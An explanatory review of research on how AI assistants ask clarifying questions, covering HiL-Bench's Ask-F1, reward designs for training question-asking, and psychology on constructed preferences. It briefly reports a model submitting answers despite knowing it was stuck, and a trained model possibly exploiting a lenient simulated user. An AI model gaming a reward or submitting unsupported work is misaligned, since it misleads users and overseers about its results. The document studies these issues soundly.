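The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the stored gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool treats very broad questions as irrelevant, and if a question covers two gaps, it returns the answer to only one.

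When Trinh and colleagues compared this matching with human judgments, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, but it accepted only 91% of the relevant ones. The other 9% would get the reply "irrelevant question", which could lead an agent to drop a sensible line of inquiry. The researchers added new phrasings for the tasks with the most wrongly rejected questions.

### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench reports how often agents pass the tasks and how well they ask. The measure of asking, *Ask-F1*, combines precision and recall in the same way as AmbigQA's $F_1$:

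$$P = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad R = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$Q$ is the set of questions the agent asked, and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ is the subset that were relevant. $B$ is the set of gaps in the task, and $B_{\text{addr}}$ is the subset that the agent's questions resolved. Irrelevant questions lower the precision $P$, and unresolved gaps lower the recall $R$.

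Suppose the Saturday request has five listed gaps: transport, budget, the wish to see modern art, the time the user must be home, and a friend who is coming along. An assistant asks four questions, each of which resolves one gap. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so its Ask-F1 is 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89. It then asks "Hills or a lake?" and "Somewhere lively or somewhere quiet?" The list contains neither preference, so both questions count as irrelevant, just as questions unrelated to the request would. Precision falls to 4/6, recall stays at 0.8, and the score drops to 0.73.

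Asking about everything lowers the score much further. In an example from the paper, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps but scores 0.145.

If every relevant question resolves a different gap, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2h}{n+b}$$

where $h$ is the number of gaps resolved, $n$ the number of questions and $b$ the number of gaps. It follows that one more question raises the expected score only if its chance of resolving a new gap is more than half the current score. After the four good questions about Saturday, that chance has to be above 44%. This threshold is the same whether the assistant is about to suggest a picnic or buy non-refundable tickets, whereas in the value-of-information calculation a large enough potential loss can justify asking about something unlikely.

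Ask-F1 can also be higher for an agent that is certain to fail than for one that could pass. According to Trinh and colleagues, an agent can't pass a task unless it resolves every gap. The assistant with four good questions scores 0.89 but fails. Another that needs ten questions to resolve all five gaps scores 0.67 but can pass. Some users would answer five unnecessary questions to get a plan that works.

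### How models scored

The table shows the results for four models from early 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
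| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

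The pass rates understate how well the models noticed gaps, because a model can resolve most of the gaps and still fail most tasks. On the database tasks, which have about four gaps each, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39%.

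Recall matters more for passing than Ask-F1 does. The paper also ranks ten models on both kinds of task combined. Their order by recall is nearly the same as their order by pass rate, with only three neighbouring pairs swapped. Their order by Ask-F1 matches the pass rates less closely. For example, GLM-5.1 asked many irrelevant questions and had a lower Ask-F1 than GPT-5.4 (30% against 34%), but it passed 21% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed only 9%.

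Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, so they were rarely in a position to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This accounted for a reported 45% of Claude's failures of one type on the database tasks, but that is 9 failures out of 20, in runs where it had no one to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 out of 20, which is better evidence of the problem but still a very small sample.

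Newer models do far better than those tested in the paper, where the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 29% of the tasks. On the public leaderboard of Elfeki and colleagues, as of 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3%. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%), but these differences are much smaller than the overall rise. Scale has made 200 of the 300 tasks public, and developers may have trained models on these or similar tasks.

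Instructions can also change the results a great deal. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% with its standard instructions. When the researchers told it that it must ask, warned it "you will fail this task if you do not ask", and forbade it to infer answers from the code, its pass rate rose to 53% and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same changes raised Claude Code's pass rate from 3% to only 12%, and the best instructions they found for it reached 15%. Codex's low initial score therefore came more from rarely asking by default than from an inability to ask well.

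HiL-Bench can't show what such an instruction would do when a request is complete, because all 300 tasks have at least three gaps. Ask-F1 isn't defined for a task with no gaps, since recall would be zero divided by zero. An agent that always asks four well-aimed questions could do very well on this benchmark and still annoy users whose requests are already complete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included the full issues in Ambig-SWE to catch this behaviour.

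### Turning Ask-F1 into a reward

When a program can calculate a score, that score can also serve as a reward for training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks many times, and training increases the likelihood of behaviour that earned higher rewards. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, this way.

They didn't use Ask-F1 itself, because a single number at the end of a long task gives the model little information about which questions were good. Instead, they reward each question separately and add a bonus for coverage:

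$$\text{reward} = \sum_{q} r(q) + \frac{|B_{\text{found}}|}{|B|}$$

Here $r(q)$ is +0.3 if question $q$ targets a listed gap, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or asks about a gap the agent has already resolved. The last term is the share of gaps the agent found.

In the Saturday example, four questions that resolve four of the five gaps score 4 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.0. The two questions about hills and quiet places lower this to 1.8. The assistant that asked ten questions and resolved all five gaps scores higher, at 2.0, whereas Ask-F1 gives the higher score to the assistant that missed a gap. With five gaps, another question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-six chance of finding a new one, but asking 50 questions to find four gaps scores −2.6.

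The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and tested them on 30 further tasks of each kind. According to the company's article *HiL Bench*, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the coding tasks. Pass rates also rose, although the model wasn't rewarded for passing. This is good evidence that the model was using the answers to its questions, not just asking them to earn reward.

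The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. This is plausible, but annotators created the gaps in both kinds of task by following the same seven criteria, so the model may partly have learned what those gaps tend to look like. Testing it on requests that real users had left incomplete would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing it on requests with no gaps.

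### Recovered utility as a reward

In October 2026, M R and colleagues trained a model on their image requests, using the share of hidden details it recovered as the reward. They call this share *recovered utility*. It doesn't score the questions themselves, so an assistant can ask any question. If the assistant makes good use of the answers, maximising this reward approximately maximises the total value of information of its questions.

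The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details of each image and trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on 290 such requests. During training, the assistant asks exactly as many questions as there are hidden details, though it doesn't know the number in advance. It makes 32 attempts at each request, and the training compares each attempt with the average:

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i$$

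Here $r_j$ is the recovered utility of attempt $j$. If an attempt recovers three quarters of the details and the average is half, its advantage $A_j$ is 0.25, and training makes its questions, reasoning and final description more likely. Easily guessed details raise every attempt's reward about equally, so they give little advantage to any one attempt.

On 78 new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When they had to guess without asking questions, the trained model did no better (13.6%, against 14.8% for the untrained one), so its gain came from asking better questions.

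The trained models were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually asked too few, and average recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with a fixed number. This isn't surprising, since they had never had to make that choice during training.

### A test with people and a photograph

M R and colleagues then compared the trained model with the untrained one in 456 sessions with 76 people. Each person had three sessions with each model. In each session, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image that matched it as closely as possible. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, and the participant could stop at any point.

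| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Participants got better images with the trained model while answering fewer questions and spending less time, though they had to read and write more. The last row compares each final image with one made from the participant's first request, using a similarity measure that is 1 for a perfect match. The gain nearly doubled but was small in both cases. The researchers did not measure how satisfied participants were or how tiring they found the questions.

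This is stronger evidence than a test with simulated users, because real people chose their own words and got impatient in their own ways. But the researchers still gave them a goal, as they would with simulated users. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, and the instructions told them to answer from what they saw and promised a bonus for a close match. If the assistant asked what the table was made of, they could check the photograph instead of deciding whether they preferred wood or marble. M R and colleagues say the photograph gave people a stable target, and that further experiments are needed for preferences that are uncertain or change.

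### Broad questions and narrow ones

With training, the model's questions became longer and broader. The untrained model often asked about one feature, such as the colour of some lanterns. The trained one more often asked questions like "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition". This would raise the score because the number of questions is limited, and a question that brings out two details adds more than a question that brings out one.

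The simulated user was supposed to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. When the researchers checked its answers to the trained model, 31% contained two or more hidden details. They don't think the model was simply exploiting the simulator, because the model's questions had at least raised the topic of nearly every detail the simulator gave. The answers also averaged only about one hidden detail, since many contained none. Even so, a stricter simulator might have taught the model to ask different questions.

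HiL-Bench's reward discourages the broad questions that the other reward encourages. Its tool would probably return "irrelevant question" to a request for all the elements of a scene, and the model would lose 0.1. How broad a question should be depends on how much a real user is willing to write in one reply, which neither reward measures.

### The case for these rewards and the risk

A laboratory can calculate both rewards for thousands of conversations without paying anyone to judge the questions, and other laboratories can repeat the test under the same rules. Both rewards also make it hard for a model to score higher just by asking more questions. HiL-Bench subtracts points for irrelevant questions, and M R and colleagues fixed the number of questions during training. Deng and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether a question was good, and this backfired.

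A model may learn to ask only the questions that the answer key can reward. A scoring mistake that would only distort a test result can change how the model treats its users when the score is used as a reward. HiL-Bench always deducts 0.1 for a question about an unlisted preference. In the image training, if the full description doesn't mention what the assistant asks about, the simulated user states no preference and the assistant has used up one of its questions. This happened with 15% of the trained model's questions. Neither setup rewards helping a user form a preference, even though a real user might be pleased with the result. DiscoverLLM tries to reward this by measuring how much clearer a simulated user's vague intent becomes.

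This hardly matters for bug reports, since an agent that stops asking about taste will probably fix more bugs. It matters more if the same model then helps people plan holidays or design kitchens. After training on either reward, an assistant may ask the Saturday user about their budget and when they need to be home, but never offer a choice between hills and a lake.

Neither study tested for this directly, but M R and colleagues compared the wording of the questions before and after training. One of their examples from the untrained model begins "What atmosphere or time of day would you like", while the examples from the trained model ask what details "should be included". A few examples can't establish a trend. The two wordings have the same answer for someone copying a photograph, but they are quite different questions for someone who hasn't yet decided what the picture should look like.

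## What questions do to the people who answer them

When a user hasn't decided what they want, a question could remind them of a forgotten wish, help them form a new one, or prompt an answer they would no longer agree with a minute later. Psychologists have studied these effects for more than fifty years, mostly with bets and prices, and researchers have recently begun to look for them in conversations with AI.

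### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared two ways of asking people what they prefer. They showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same:

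$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95, \qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. A student who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money for it than for the other bet in the pair.

Most students did the opposite. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. They also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were just as high when their prices later contradicted the choice, so they weren't indifferent between the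 two bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. This favours the bet with the $16 prize. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less.

Imaginary bets give people little reason to think hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for money. These students saw each pair three times, with a reminder of their earlier choices before the final one. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports the same effect in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own money. Among the bets with favourable odds, they chose the safe one 229 times and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or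 81%.

If an assistant asked these players which bet they would rather play, it would often reach the opposite conclusion than if it asked what each bet was worth to them. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, treats the failure of this assumption as part of the evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them.

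The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out in 1991 that some researchers assume people have an answer ready for any question, while others assume people have only a few basic values and must work out the rest. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take the second view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied similar ideas to shopping in 1998, arguing that consumers use different strategies for different decisions and that the strategy affects what they choose.

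### An irrelevant number in the question

A question can also influence an answer by mentioning a number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and Belgian chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, which has nothing to do with taste. Then they named the most they would pay for each one. Any of their answers could lead to a real purchase.

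The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues argue that people's first answer is largely arbitrary and that they then keep their later answers consistent with it. They tested this by asking 44 students how much money they would need to listen to three unpleasant sounds again. Before pricing each sound, students considered hearing it again for a set amount. For some, this was 10 cents for the first sound, 50 for the second and 90 for the third, while the others considered the same amounts in reverse order. The first amount still had more influence than the latest one when students priced the third sound.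 Those who had started with 10 cents and just considered 90 wanted an average of 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 and just considered 10 wanted 63.

If people behave this way with an assistant, they may state a larger budget when it first asks "Would you spend €80 on Saturday?" than when it starts with €20. Their later answers would probably fit whichever budget they had named, so consistent answers throughout a conversation don't prove that they had a budget in mind at the start. The size of any such effect is uncertain, because economists who later repeated one of the experiments with sounds found a weaker effect.

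### Did people have the preference all along?

These results don't prove that people lack preferences until someone asks. In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that mental shortcuts can do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values". If so, a bad question may distort how someone reports a preference without creating a new one.

The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in the 1990s. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them reliably, so their first answers are rough and should improve with experience. Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, later argued that people also have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until people encounter something that suits them. For example, someone who has never seen an exhibition of modern art may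 already be disposed to enjoy one.

If Plott is right, people who start with different questions should give increasingly similar answers as they gain experience. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 132 people, who first heard an unpleasant sound. Some then considered hearing it again for 10 cents, some for 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. Over nine rounds, they all stated how much they would want to be paid to hear it again, and they heard it whenever a randomly drawn payment was high enough. The 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group wanted 60, and the gap didn't narrow over the nine rounds.

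A market didn't remove the difference either. Another 53 students bid against each other in small groups to be paid for listening to the sounds. Bids within each group became more alike, but groups that had started with 10 cents kept bidding well below those that had started with a dollar. The average bids for a minute of noise were 67 cents and $2.11. This counts against Plott's hypothesis, although a 25-minute session gives people much less practice than years of ordinary shopping.

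In another experiment, however, 90 students ranked the sound among everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The number each student started with affected the price they set but made no measurable difference to this ranking. So their dislike of the sound may have been fairly stable even though the price they put on it was not. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

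There is also evidence that people don't mention everything they want. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people listed what mattered to them in an important decision and consistently left out nearly half of their own objectives. A good question could remind them of the rest, but some people may accept an objective because it sounds sensible when someone else suggests it.

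*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written instructions to an AI agent with choices they had made. As few as two choices predicted what someone would choose as well as the written instructions did. Ellis and Huang attribute this result largely to people's difficulty in putting preferences into words, which fits the view that people already had the preferences. The result doesn't rule out that people construct preferences as they choose, because someone who made up their first choice and then stayed consistent with it would also be predictable.

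A stronger test would ask randomly assigned groups different questions, let everyone try the options, and later offer everyone the same choice. The groups should end up making similar choices if people are discovering preferences they already have. If people are constructing preferences instead, the groups may keep choosing differently and be equally happy with their choices.

An answer that depends on the question may not reflect a new preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes constructed preferences, in which people weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts, from answers with no preference behind them and from effects of wording or order. Suppose an assistant asks, "A hike or an exhibition?" and the user picks the exhibition because the question made them realise they would like somewhere quiet. The assistant can use that reason.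 If they picked the exhibition only because it came last, they would have picked the hike had the order been reversed, and the assistant has learned very little about them.

### Changing only the wording

AI researchers have known about this psychology for decades. In 2002, Carenini and Poole's *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* discussed its implications for programs that ask people about their preferences. Experiments in which AI researchers vary the question are more recent.

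In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and an algorithm infers what they value. The algorithm has to assume something about how people make these comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit that assumption.

Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then compared pairs of short paths. One way to compare paths is to add up the points collected along each. Another is to ask how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which the researchers call *regret*. In both cases, the algorithm turns the difference into a probability:

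$$P(\text{path 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the points collected on the two paths or, under the second assumption, the negative of each path's regret. In an invented example, each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On path 1 it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins, for a total of 0 points. On path 2 it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. If the comparison is based on points, path 1 is preferred with a probability of 0.95. But the best possible final total is 41 after path 1 and 44 after path 2, so if the comparison is based on regret, path 2 is preferred with the same probability.

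Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group of nine people "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third group of nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards counting points, a statistically significant effect that they describe as relatively small. The question about decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

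In a follow-up with ten people per group, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The question about decision-making had no significant effect in the intended direction. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, luck included, but it significantly moved their answers towards judging the driver's decisions. So a question's wording can affect answers in ways its writer doesn't expect. With such small groups, the lack of a significant effect elsewhere is only weak evidence that wording made no difference.

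Other interventions worked better. When participants saw the points or the regret for each path, or learned to calculate them beforehand, their answers moved clearly towards the intended way of judging. But these experiments tested how people express a preference, not whether a question changes what they want. The researchers had taught everyone the same scoring rules, and the reworded questions called for somewhat different judgments. A participant who always wanted the vehicle to reach the goal could still answer the three questions differently.

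### When the assistant's questions leave people unchanged

A more direct test, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), found no effect. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about articles they might read, rules for valid email addresses, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes/no questions or presented examples to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences without being questioned.

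Afterwards, people in each subject area judged the same set of new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that, for each case, about the same share of people answered "yes" whether they had answered GPT-4's questions or written a paragraph. If the questions had pushed people towards particular opinions, those shares should have differed.

This is evidence against a large, consistent effect, but smaller effects, or ones that differ from person to person, are still possible. The study had 388 participants, with only 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. In a group that small, the share answering "yes" to a single case can easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance. The comparison would also miss changes that cancel out. If a question about hunger made one person more tolerant of stealing bread and another less tolerant, the average would stay the same. Writing a paragraph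 may also lead people to form preferences, so neither group shows what people would have said without any preparation.

Participants reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. One person who wrote a paragraph seems to have needed such help. They wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. They may have forgotten about university addresses, or made up the rule because the task called for one.

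Weeks of conversation with AI can change whether people would choose it for discussing personal issues. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI for 28 days. Some were assigned personal topics, some were assigned non-personal topics and some chose freely. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the free-choice group, but fell slightly in the non-personal group, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The change therefore depended on what people talked about, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI's questions from the effects of its advice, its sympathy or people's familiarity with it.

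### Checking less after answering

A clarifying question can also affect what people do with the assistant's answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 180 people into two groups of 90. Everyone worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked one group two questions before making its recommendation and gave the other group its recommendation straight away.

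Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, participants had to buy a smart lock that could be installed within a week, but they could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked which option they preferred, listing an advantage and a drawback of each, and its recommendation matched their choice. For any part it hadn't asked about, the assistant picked one of that part's two options at random.

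The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Of the three recommendations each participant saw, one met every requirement and the other two each broke a single requirement. For example, a recommendation might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but suggest a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the mistake by checking the text against the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or accepted the whole recommendation.

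| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, ones with a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit a personal preference | 19% | 11% |
| Correctly named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reading | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the mistake. People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its work, but their general trust in it was about the same.

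Some of the extra acceptance was warranted, because the assistant's recommendations fitted people's preferences better after it had asked about them, so people had less to change. But a better fit on one point doesn't justify accepting a recommendation that breaks a requirement. When the assistant had asked questions, people accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake in a part it had asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the parts they had discussed.

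Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people checked less because they had answered questions or because the text matched their choices. To separate these explanations, they would need a group whose preferences the assistant already knew and followed without asking.

The experiment measured *reliance*, meaning how willing people were to use the recommendation unchanged, but not whether their preferences changed. The researchers didn't record what participants wanted before the questions, and they treated each answer as the person's preference. Someone who chose to install the lock themselves may have wanted to from the start, or may have formed that wish on reading the two options. Either way, they could then accept a recommendation that followed their choice but missed the deadline.

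### Questions about features and questions about items

Assistants can ask about general features, as in "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?", or ask people to compare particular items, such as two films. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, surveyed 328 people about which kind of question they preferred. Participants read eight scenarios, in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to definite, and chose between responses that used the two kinds of question.

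When the user's needs were vague, participants mostly chose questions about features. As the needs became more definite, they increasingly chose comparisons between items, which overtook feature questions in the later scenarios. Only 21% of participants considered feature questions effective in every situation, and 25% said the same of comparisons.

The order makes sense for films, since most people can name a genre they like, and two titles are easier to compare once the assistant has ruled out the others. It may work less well for unfamiliar products, because people may need examples or an explanation before they can answer a question about a feature, as in the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues.

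Xia and colleagues measured which questions people liked, but their participants were reading about someone else's needs, not looking for a film for themselves. The survey therefore can't show whether either kind of question helps people work out what they want. An early question about genre may feel natural but lead people to settle on a familiar kind of film when they might have preferred something they wouldn't have thought to name.

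## Benchmarks with users who do not yet know what they want

In most benchmarks, the simulated user can answer any question that its stored description covers. In 2026, two research groups built simulated users that start out unaware of most of their preferences and can't state one until the assistant brings it up in the right way. DiscoverLLM does this for writing and drawing, and CoShop for shopping.

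### From "animal" to "cat"

DiscoverLLM (Kim et al.) represents what the user wants as a set of trees. Each tree covers one aspect of the work, such as its subject or tone, and runs from a broad requirement to more specific ones. For example, if the user wants a poem, one tree might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". When the conversation starts, the user knows only that the poem should include an animal.

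After each response from the assistant, the simulator updates the set of requirements that the user is aware of:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{v \in \mathcal{R}(I_t) : \phi(r_t, v) = 1\}$$

Here $I_t$ is the set at turn $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ contains the requirements one step below those already in $I_t$. $\phi(r_t, v)$ is 1 if the response $r_t$ asks about requirement $v$ directly or shows something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. If the assistant writes a poem about a dog, the user realises that they want a pet, because a dog is one. The next requirement down is then "includes a cat".

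The user can only talk about requirements in $I_t$. Someone who has got as far as "pet" can't answer "What type of pet?" and can only say something like "maybe another type of pet?" Similarly, the user who wants a personal essay can't answer "What type of unique tone?" because they haven't yet thought of "personal but composed", which is under "unique tone" in their tree. An overly personal draft at least makes them realise that they want something personal.

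A question can work as well as a draft if it names a specific option. "Should the pet be a cat?" makes the user aware of that option, just as a poem about a cat would. So under the model, concrete possibilities work better than open questions, whether the assistant puts them in a draft or in a question.

Near misses, meaning related options that don't match, also help the user discover a requirement. Each one, such as a dog when the tree specifies "cat", counts for 0.25. The simulator draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each requirement. When near misses add up to more than the threshold, the requirement moves from "undiscovered" to "emerging", and the user can hint at it. The second time this happens, it becomes "discovered", and the user can name it. With a threshold of 0.4, a dog and a rabbit (0.5 together) would make "cat" emerge, and two more near misses would let the user ask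 for a cat.

Kim and colleagues build the trees backwards from finished stories, news articles and drawings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the specific requirements that a work meets, makes them more general step by step, and arranges the results into trees. A typical work has five or six trees with 27 requirements in all. Crowd workers checked 314 linked pairs of requirements, each with a broader and a narrower one. They judged that 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the work, and that the narrower one was clearly more specific in 85% of those.

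### Rewarding an assistant for what the user realises

The trees make it possible to count how much each response helped, and Kim and colleagues use this count as a training reward:

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\, n_t - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

The first two terms give the number of requirements the user has just become aware of. The last term penalizes length, where $n_t$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, $\tau$ is the number allowed without penalty, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra token. In most of the training, $\tau$ was 250 and $\lambda$ was 0.001. A response of 650 tokens that makes the user aware of two new requirements therefore scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a short question that the user can't answer scores 0.

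The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on simulated conversations and tested them on 100 new works of each kind, with five turns per conversation. The table shows the share of requirements that users became aware of, excluding those that all or none of the tested models uncovered.

| Model | Task | No special instructions | Told to help users explore | Best trained version |
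|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories | 38.2% | 37.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Articles | 49.1% | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Drawings | 45.6% | 40.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Stories | 35.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Articles | 40.7% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Drawings | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.9% |

The scores in the last column are slightly inflated, because each comes from the best of three or four trained versions for that task, chosen after scoring. Still, training helped in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama's articles, where the trained model offered variations on structural conventions that every article has to follow.

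Llama did worse when told to help users explore, because it mostly responded with open questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Qwen did better with the same instructions because it offered concrete options. CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama that other researchers trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, also scored below Llama without that training on all three tasks. This weakness wouldn't show on a benchmark whose users can answer every question.

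One test conversation was about a story in which a fugitive from a corporation turns out to be its CEO. Both the untrained and the trained Qwen wrote a draft, and the user was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology. The untrained model kept revising small details, while the trained one offered three different directions. These helped the user realise that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

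The highest-scoring version of the Qwen model alternated between offering options and developing a single draft. A version from an early stage of training almost always offered options, and on stories it scored no better than the untrained model. Developing a single draft can also make the user aware of a more specific preference.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the test with other language models simulating the user, and the trained Llama still outperformed the best alternative by 6 to 9%. But all these simulated users follow the same update rule, so the result can't show that real people form preferences this way.

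### Seventy-five people with no assigned goal

To test whether the training helps real people, Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: the untrained Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help them explore, or a trained version. Participants picked a topic from a list and exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. They could work out what they wanted as they went along because they had no target to reproduce, unlike the people who described a photograph for M R and colleagues.

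People rated both the conversation and the finished text higher with the trained model, and spent less time on the task. But the differences in how many people rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10 were small, at 84% with the trained model, 80% with the untrained model and 72% with the one with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model's lead over the untrained one is one person. The trained model's advantage was clearer in the first rating, which participants gave after three turns.

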